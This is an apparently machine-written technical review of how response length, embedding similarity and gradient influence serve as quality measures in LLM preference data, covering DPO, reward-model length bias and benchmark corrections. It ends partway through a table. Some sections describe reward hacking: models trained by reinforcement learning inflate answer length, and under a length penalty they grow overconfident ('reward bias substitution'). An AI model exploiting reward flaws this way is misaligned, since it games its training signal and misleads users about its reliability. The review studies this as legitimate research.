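# Length, semantic similarity and gradients as measures of response quality in LLM preference data

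## Preference data and three ways to score a response

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two or more responses from a language model and a record of which response a judge preferred. Developers use them near the end of training to make a model's answers more helpful or less harmful. *BPO* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical dataset as tens of thousands of prompts with just two responses each. Some examples improve a model, some have no effect, and some make it worse. To find the good ones, people who build or filter such data often rely on a proxy, an easily computed quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Two common proxies are the length of a response and the similarity in meaning between responses. Another approach, which takes more computation, calculates how training on an example would change the model's parameters, the millions or billions of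 numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose a user types "Is it safe to leave cooked rice out overnight?" and a model produces two answers. One has 21 words: "No. Spores that survive cooking can multiply at room temperature and make you ill. Refrigerate it within an hour or two." The other has 37 words: "Rice is a staple food eaten all over the world. Many people leave it out after dinner, and opinions differ on whether that matters. It is always a good idea to use your own judgement about food." If an annotator picks the shorter answer, the two answers form a preference pair. In the usual notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).

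The annotator can be a person or another model. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace human annotators. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Model judges can be misled by padding. The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

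### How a pair trains a model

A developer can use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that the probability of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the resulting loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

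$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the short rice answer 1.2 and the long one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that the short one is preferred is 0.69, and the loss on this pair is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the loss, so the scores have meaning only relative to each other.

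Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Under that penalised objective, the reward for which a given language model is optimal equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability for the response and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt the extra term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward margin,

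$$m_\theta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

and direct preference optimization (DPO) puts it where the difference in scores used to be:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ generates response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from that copy. If training has raised the log-probability of the short rice answer by 3 and lowered that of the long one by 5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.8 and the loss is again 0.37.

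The gradient of this loss is the vector that lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss changes when that parameter moves. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, so the bracketed term makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ weights each pair. At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every margin is zero and every weight is one half. After that, the weight shrinks for pairs the model already orders correctly (0.31 at a margin of 0.8) and rises towards one for pairs it gets badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. DPO is still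 in use. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the LLM-jp project aligned its newest models by supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) followed by DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

Length gets into the margin by plain arithmetic, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, split the margin in two to show this:

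$$m_\theta = \beta\left[\bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell\right]$$

The quantities $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average log-ratios per token for the chosen and rejected responses, $\bar r$ is their mean, $\Delta\ell$ is the chosen length minus the rejected length, and $\bar\ell$ is the mean length. If the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02, the model has not learned to distinguish the two responses, and the second term is zero because $\bar r_w=\bar r_l$. But the first term is $0.02\times100=2$, which with $\beta=0.1$ gives a margin of 0.2 in favour of the longer response.

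### Which pairs to keep, and how many per prompt

Generating another response costs much less than getting a human label. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, note that the usual practice is still to generate a few responses per prompt and label either one pair or all of them. They propose generating a larger pool and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators. Choosing among pairs is hard to avoid as the pool grows, since $k$ responses make $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is six for four responses and 120 for sixteen.

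There is no settled answer to how many of those pairs each prompt should have, a number Wang and colleagues call the prompt's knowledge depth. They argue that typical datasets have too many prompts and too few responses to each. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found some evidence against this in a small experiment comparing ways of building pairs for a model that writes sonnets. With 65 pairs, DPO improved the model's score on chrF, a measure of character overlap with a reference text, by 0.28 points. With 325 pairs from only 65 prompts, it brought no improvement and training became unstable. Because the gains and the model were both tiny, the result is more a reason to be careful about repeating prompts than a general finding about depth.

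Pairs also differ in value for at least two other reasons. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, whatever the quality of the rejected ones. This is a reason to doubt any measure that treats the two responses alike. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. If this is right, no score based only on the text can be correct for every model.

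### Token count, cosine similarity and gradient

The cheapest measure is the token count of a response,

$$\ell(y)=|y|,$$

or, for a pair, the difference $\Delta\ell=|y_w|-|y_l|$. It needs no model beyond the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

Semantic similarity takes an embedding model, which maps a text to a vector of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two responses with embeddings $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

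$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_1,\mathbf{e}_2)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}_2}{\|\mathbf{e}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_2\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at a right angle. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made this comparison practical at scale by giving each sentence its own embedding. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences then took about five seconds, compared with about 65 hours using the language model BERT, which had to process every pair together. Swapping the two responses leaves the cosine unchanged, so the cosine alone cannot show which response is better.

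The gradient measure starts from the loss $L(z;\theta)$ on one training example $z$ and takes

$$\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta),$$

which for a preference pair is the DPO gradient above. Its use becomes clear from a single training step. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, restate the standard argument for plain gradient descent. A step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$, and the loss on some other example $z'$ then changes by approximately

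$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta L(z';\theta),\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product. Training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ if the two gradients point in the same direction, raises it if they point in opposite directions, and barely changes it if they are at right angles. The influence of $z$ is this estimate summed over training and computed against a chosen validation set. Unlike a token count, it depends on the model as well as the text.

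Influence is slow to compute. Zhang and colleagues needed almost ten hours on one H100 processor to compute it for 5,000 pairs with a model of about a billion parameters. Two scores that only require running the model forwards, without gradients, took five minutes. To save storage, researchers compress each gradient into a shorter vector called a gradient feature. Xia and colleagues used 8,192 numbers per example.

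The gradient also depends on length. In ordinary fine-tuning, where the loss is an average over tokens, Xia and colleagues found that longer responses have smaller gradients. DPO sums over tokens instead, and Kim and colleagues argue that a longer total length makes its gradient larger.

### Judging, labelling and selecting

A measure of response quality has three uses that are easy to confuse. It can be used to judge how good a response is, to label a pair by deciding which response goes in the chosen slot, or to select which pairs to include in the training set. Judging requires the measure to be accurate for each response. Labelling can tolerate errors on many individual responses as long as the measure usually puts the two responses in a pair in the right order. Selection doesn't have to involve deciding which response is better.

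Labelling by model size shows how much the first two can differ. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes DPO experiments that used no judge. Two models answered each prompt, and the larger model's answer was always marked as chosen. A model's parameter count is not a sensible grade for a single answer, but it is at least worth testing as a rule for ordering pairs.

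Length can also help with selecting pairs, even though preferring the longer answer would give the wrong label in the rice example. Kim and colleagues used length differences to decide which already labelled pairs to leave out. They sorted a dataset into fifths by the absolute difference in length and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the fifth with the smallest differences lost 0.38 points on tests of general ability, while the one trained on the fifth with the largest lost 2.19. Their gains in preference accuracy were nearly the same, at 3.20 and 3.12 points. The length difference was therefore somewhat useful for predicting forgetting, but of little use for predicting how well the model would learn the preferences.

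A measure that picks good responses can also still build poor pairs. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), one scoring rule was the best on a validation set at picking a single answer from a batch. The preregistered prediction was that a model trained on DPO pairs built with this rule would come within 0.04 of one trained on a reference rule's pairs, but the model fell short. Picking a winner uses only the top of a ranking, whereas a pair also needs a loser, and a rule can be good at choosing winners but not losers. It therefore helps to separate labeling from evaluation in selection experiments. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for example, uses one language model to label the selected pairs and another to evaluate the result.

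### The benchmarks

To test a selection method, researchers train a model on the selected pairs and evaluate it, often on one of two benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues introduced the first, MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing and mathematics. GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10, and the model's final score is the average over all 160 answers.

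AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model both respond to each one, and a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily response length changes this rate. A version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

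Their remedy is a regression. For each tested model they fit the judge's preferences on instruction $x$ with

$$P(\text{tested model wins on }x)=\sigma\left(a+b\tanh\frac{d_x}{s}+c_x\right)$$

where $a$ captures the overall difference in quality between the two models, $d_x$ is the difference in length between their responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, $b$ measures how strongly length sways the judge, and $c_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so that very large differences in length add little more. They then set the length term to zero and average $\sigma(a+c_x)$ over all instructions, which gives the length-controlled win rate. If $a+c_x$ is $-0.3$ and the length term is 0.8, for instance, the fitted chance of winning is 62% and the controlled one 43%.

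With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the same test ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This increase is based on 38 models and is statistically borderline ($p=0.07$). The method also assumes that models should be compared as if their answers were equally long, which is debatable when an answer is longer because it contains more content.

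MT-Bench and AlpacaEval date from 2023 and the length control from 2024, and their GPT-4 judges are now several generations old. The benchmark scores are still usable for comparing methods within one experiment, but comparing them across papers requires care. For example, the main BPO experiments used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the AlpacaEval baseline, so their win rates are not directly comparable to those measured against GPT-4 Turbo.

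## Length in human preference labels and in reward models

Ranking responses by token count makes sense only if people tend to prefer longer responses, and they do, but only slightly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer response was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in three public preference datasets. Reward models trained on those pairs gave scores that closely followed length, and language models trained on the scores wrote much longer answers. The experiments used Llama-7B, a model from early 2023, so these results come from an earlier generation of reward models. The process behind them is still relevant because later attempts to remove length from the reward have had problems too.

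### A mild skew in the labels

For the WebGPT dataset, human annotators compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, a set of technical questions from StackExchange, the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has no human labels. A language model wrote both responses in each pair and was told, for example, to be unhelpful in one of them.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
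| Longer response preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean response length in the dataset (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Mean output length before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean output length after reinforcement learning | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The largest skew is in the dataset without human labels, so human taste can't be the only cause. Larger collections of human votes have a skew similar to WebGPT's. The survey of earlier work in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of human votes in Chatbot Arena. The skew is stronger when the lengths differ a lot. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analysed 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators in the MultiPref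 dataset. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99).

Length is therefore a poor predictor of which answer in a single pair people prefer. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer was about six points better than chance. But the trained reward model was only about six points better than that rule, and its scores depended heavily on length. To measure this dependence, Singhal and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt and computed the correlation between length and reward within each group.

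Whether the link with length is positive or negative depends on what the labels measure. All three datasets concern helpfulness. For harmlessness, a short refusal is often the best response. When the same researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness labels, the correlation was about −0.3, and reinforcement learning did not make the answers longer.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning they could get without a reward model. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In place of the learned reward they put

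$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the token count of the response and $L$ is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target and falls on either side of it. With $L=156$, a 100-token answer scores 0.64 and a 230-token answer 0.53. Content plays no part, so one word repeated until it filled 156 tokens would score 1.

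A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared each trained model with its starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won, with its mean answer length in tokens in brackets. The last row shows the result of sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest, with no training.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
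|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The sampling error on 500 comparisons is about two points, so the first two rows are practically equal. On these benchmarks, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences did no better than a formula that counts tokens.

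The simulated annotators' preference for long answers may explain most of the result on Stack, where picking the longest of eight answers did almost as well as training. It does not explain most of the result on WebGPT and RLCD, where the longest-of-eight answers were longer than the length-trained model's but won far less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty matters here. Repetitive filler is unlike anything the starting model would write, so the penalty may push the model to reach the target length with more description instead. The drop in the third row on WebGPT and RLCD fits this explanation, though they offer it only as a hypothesis.

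The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the reward models of 2023 than for length as a measure of quality. Rewarding length can improve a model on average when something else keeps the text sensible, but that is no reason to trust length when comparing two particular answers.

### How training amplifies the skew

A preference of 56% for longer answers became, on WebGPT, a model whose answers were more than twice as long. This takes several steps.

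A reward model first learns whatever features predict the labels. Length is easy to detect and predicts the preferred response on most pairs, while correctness is hard to detect. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's margin on every training pair over five passes through the data. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The pairs with large positive margins were mostly ones in which the longer response had won. The model's confident mistakes were overwhelmingly pairs in which the shorter response had won but the model scored the longer one higher.

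A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even if the model doesn't exaggerate the preference for length in its training data. Suppose the model learned only to add a fixed bonus to the longer response. On WebGPT, the bonus that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is $\log(0.557/0.443)\approx0.23$, which predicts that the longer response is preferred 55.7% of the time, exactly as in the data. If the model has learned little else, this small bonus accounts for most of the difference between scores. A skew of 56% can therefore lead to a correlation of 0.72, because correlation measures how consistently the reward follows length, and a small bonus can be very consistent.

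Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score. A bonus of 0.23 for the longer answer means that it is slightly more likely to be preferred, but during training the language model can gain that bonus on every prompt. If the reward keeps rising with length, only the drift penalty and the cap on output length limit how long the outputs become. In all three datasets, the mean output after PPO was longer than the mean response in the preference data, so the reward model was scoring answers longer than those it had typically been trained on.

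Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the gain in reward from PPO came from length. They sorted outputs into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT the mean reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so only 2% of the gain occurred within bins. This share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is based on few comparable answers, because PPO had moved nearly all of them into longer bins. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept more overlap in length before and after PPO, the WebGPT share was 15%.

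Balancing the preference data by length does not reliably solve this problem. The researchers discarded pairs until the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer, and by the same amounts. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing gave a good result only on Stack, where the new model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The Stack data evidently contained something other than length for the reward model to learn.

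DPO lengthens answers too. In the same study, it raised the mean answer length on WebGPT from 100 tokens to 164. Ferrara and colleagues found that the size of a skew does not predict how much DPO will amplify it. The MultiPref annotators favoured Markdown formatting almost as much as length, with log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99. DPO added 96 tokens to the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 to those of an 8-billion-parameter model, while the share of answers with Markdown hardly changed. SamPO, a variant of DPO designed to remove the effect of summing over tokens in DPO's margin, produced even longer answers than DPO in this experiment, which counts against the obvious explanation that the sum causes the added length.

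### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models are much more accurate, but style still overrides correctness in many of them. RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with correct and incorrect answers written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, and the incorrect answer does in Hard pairs. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which they describe as the leading model on another benchmark, RewardBench, in December 2025. It scored 92.8% on Easy pairs and 52.4% on Hard pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a widely used open dataset. It scored 87.6% on Easy pairs and 42.4%, worse than guessing,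 on Hard pairs.

The usual remedy in industry, according to the same paper, is to collect more pairs and discard those that show the bias. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, and its models are among the most resistant to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Lamparth and colleagues tested three of these models and a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI on 64 answers to each of several hundred AlpacaEval prompts. The average correlation between length and reward within a prompt ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. The 2023 correlations were 0.55 to 0.72, but much of the difference probably comes from the prompts and answers used, because an older reward model in the same test scored only 0.17. The contrast between the older and recent models was clearer on mathematics problems, where the correlation was 0.30 for the older model and between −0.02 and 0.03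 for the four recent ones.

Simple corrections applied after training mostly exchange one kind of error for another. Shinoda and colleagues tried using regression to estimate how reward depends on length, then subtracting the estimate. For GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, this lowered Easy accuracy from 86.7% to 69.5% and raised Hard accuracy from 45.7% to 67.0%. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles stayed near 71%, so the correction removed the reliance on style without improving the underlying judgement. The same method overcorrected another model, FsfairX. Easy accuracy fell to 59.6% and Hard accuracy rose to 80.1%, so the corrected model favoured the plainer answer.

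### Penalising length

All of these corrections look good or bad according to scores on fixed pairs. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model against a corrected reward to see what it would do. They subtracted a charge for every token:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\lambda$ sets the size of the length penalty. At $\lambda=8$, a response that is 50 tokens longer than another must score four points higher on the reward model to tie with it after the penalty.

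The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt (four in this experiment) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers trained for 600 steps with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

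They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer to a factual question. For TriviaQA, each model also stated how confident it was. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Starting model | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
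| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers and left the MMLU score unchanged. But with the larger penalty, the model got many more open questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence, and its confidence became less predictive of which answers were right. Reinforcement learning without the penalty caused none of these problems. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution, in which a correction reduces the reward the model gains from one flaw in the reward signal and training then exploits another.

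The proposed explanation is that hedging takes words. Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording, so a penalty on length removes qualifications that did not raise the score anyway. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident wording caused the change. The rise in confidence is also small. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of them came from lower accuracy. The accuracy estimate at $\lambda=8$ is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the changes at $\lambda=4$ are at or near the limit of statistical significance.

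There was also little length bias to remove. Without a penalty, training lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token cap limited their growth. The larger penalty made them much shorter than the starting model's answers. The experiment is strong evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about what happens when a penalty only offsets real excess length.

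In a second case, Ferrara and colleagues trained a model with R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, at its published strength. The answers fell sharply to an average of 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. The annotators had favoured both length and formatting, and when length was penalised the model used more formatting.

### Why a fixed test set cannot show where the bias went

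A fixed test set can show how a corrected reward model scores responses collected in advance, but training will produce new ones. How the new responses differ depends on which features occur together in the starting model's writing. A correction that discourages length will also discourage care if the model's longer answers tend to be its more careful ones, but it will improve the answers if the longer ones tend to be padded. The reward model gets the same test score in both cases.

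Lamparth and colleagues turn this into a proof with a small example. Each response has three numerical features. Two have no value in themselves and can stand for length and confidence, and the third is true quality. The flawed reward adds up all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. In the starting model's responses, length has a correlation $\rho_c$ with confidence and $\rho_q$ with quality. If $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, switching from the flawed reward to the corrected one changes the trained model's averages by

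$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\rho_c}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\rho_q}{\beta}$$

Both correlations are properties of the starting model, and the test set contains no information about them. Four starting models can therefore give four different outcomes with the same two rewards and test set. The table shows these outcomes for $\beta=1$.

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
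|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Neither adding more pairs to the test set nor knowing the true quality of every response in it would help. The proof assumes that the test responses come from a source other than the starting model, which is normal for public benchmarks.

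The same problem appears with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues applied the regression correction described above to five of them. The average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled AlpacaEval answers, but rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt. The same-prompt correlation is the relevant one for a system choosing between answers, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. When the Allen Institute's reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the correction lowered the share of correct picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

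They recommend testing a correction by examining the responses it leads to. A developer would optimise against the reward before and after the correction, either with a short training run or by picking the highest-scoring of many samples. They would then compare the two sets of outputs on true quality and on features the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Because the outcome depends on the starting model, they advise using at least two from different model families. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed and had not moved elsewhere.

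This protocol can rule out substitution only among the features that researchers have measured. It also needs a measure of true quality that is independent of the reward. TriviaQA provides one for factual questions, but most prompts in preference data have no answer key. Preference labels can't replace an answer key, because Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference judgements alone cannot distinguish a feature that makes responses better from one that all annotators are equally biased towards. If annotators prefer longer answers, we need other evidence to tell whether they are right, such as tests that vary length while holding correctness fixed.

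## Whether a longer answer contains more information

Longer answers can state more facts, so annotators who prefer them may be responding to the extra information. Some prompts also call for longer answers than others. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) gives the example that users who ask for an explanation suited to a five-year-old tend to want detail, while users who ask what makes garlic taste hot want a direct reply.

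An answer to the question about cooked rice might state three facts in 40 words: bacterial spores survive cooking, they multiply at room temperature, and they can make people ill. A second answer might take 160 words to state the same three facts, adding only an introduction, a restatement and some general advice about food. A third might also have 160 words but state nine facts, including how soon to refrigerate the rice and why reheating does not make it safe. The second and third answers score the same on length, although the second is no more informative than the first. The usefulness of length as a measure therefore depends on how often the extra words in real answers add facts.

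### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judges mainly through information. They split the quality of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$, as annotator $e$ sees it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x)$$

Desirability, $D_e$, is the probability that the annotator accepts the response. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass, $H_e$, is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. The paper measures it with conditional entropy, a statistic for how much a text adds to what the instruction already determines. The paper assumes that desirability and information mass add together, and its experiments test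 whether each one affects the win rate.

A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval instructions under various prompts, then compared each answer with the one it gave when prompted normally. A win rate of 50% therefore means no difference. In the first experiment, the researchers kept information mass roughly constant and varied desirability. Prompts for biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or rambling answers brought the win rate well below 50%, and prompts for relevant or logical ones raised it. In one condition, the researchers pasted the normal answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without adding information. The tripled answer lost to the single copy more often than it won, so GPT-4 was evidently not just rewarding length.

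In the second experiment, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers and placed no other demands on the content. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones 65.8%. A panel of 25 people who work in the technology industry gave similar results, at 10.8% and 61.6%, so the preference for detail isn't limited to a model judge. But the prompts changed both length and content, so it's hard to tell which the judges were responding to.

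The researchers also had GPT-4 answer every instruction in five length bands.

| Requested length (words) | Mean length (words) | Entropy per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

From the first band to the last, length grew more than sixfold while entropy grew by a quarter, and more than half of the entropy increase came between the first two bands. If entropy is a fair measure of information, longer answers contain much less additional information than their length suggests. The win rate fell in the last band, although entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. Entropy also does not measure truth, so an invented fact can raise it as much as a real one.

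AdapAlpaca controls for length in evaluation by comparing each answer with a reference answer from the same length band. On ordinary AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rate of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model by 8.3 points while lengthening its answers from 184 words to 267. On AdapAlpaca, the gain was 7.0 points. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different reference answers, but it suggests that most of DPO's gain came from something other than length.

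Hu and colleagues also criticise the length-controlled win rate, which was 35.2% for the concise answers, compared with 10.8% from the human panel. This is weaker evidence against the correction than they suggest, because the correction is meant to remove the effect of length, whereas the panel was judging short answers that had probably left things out. Still, the 24-point gap shows how far the controlled rate can be from people's actual choices.

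### Padding a correct answer

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a solution can be made much longer without changing its result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation but the same result, which brought the average to 477 words.

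The table gives the share of problems on which each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. Without a length bias, the first two columns would be equal. The last column shows accuracy on padded solutions after the researchers applied a correction inside the reward model.

| Reward model | Correct solution, unpadded | Correct solution, padded | Padded, after correction |
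|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

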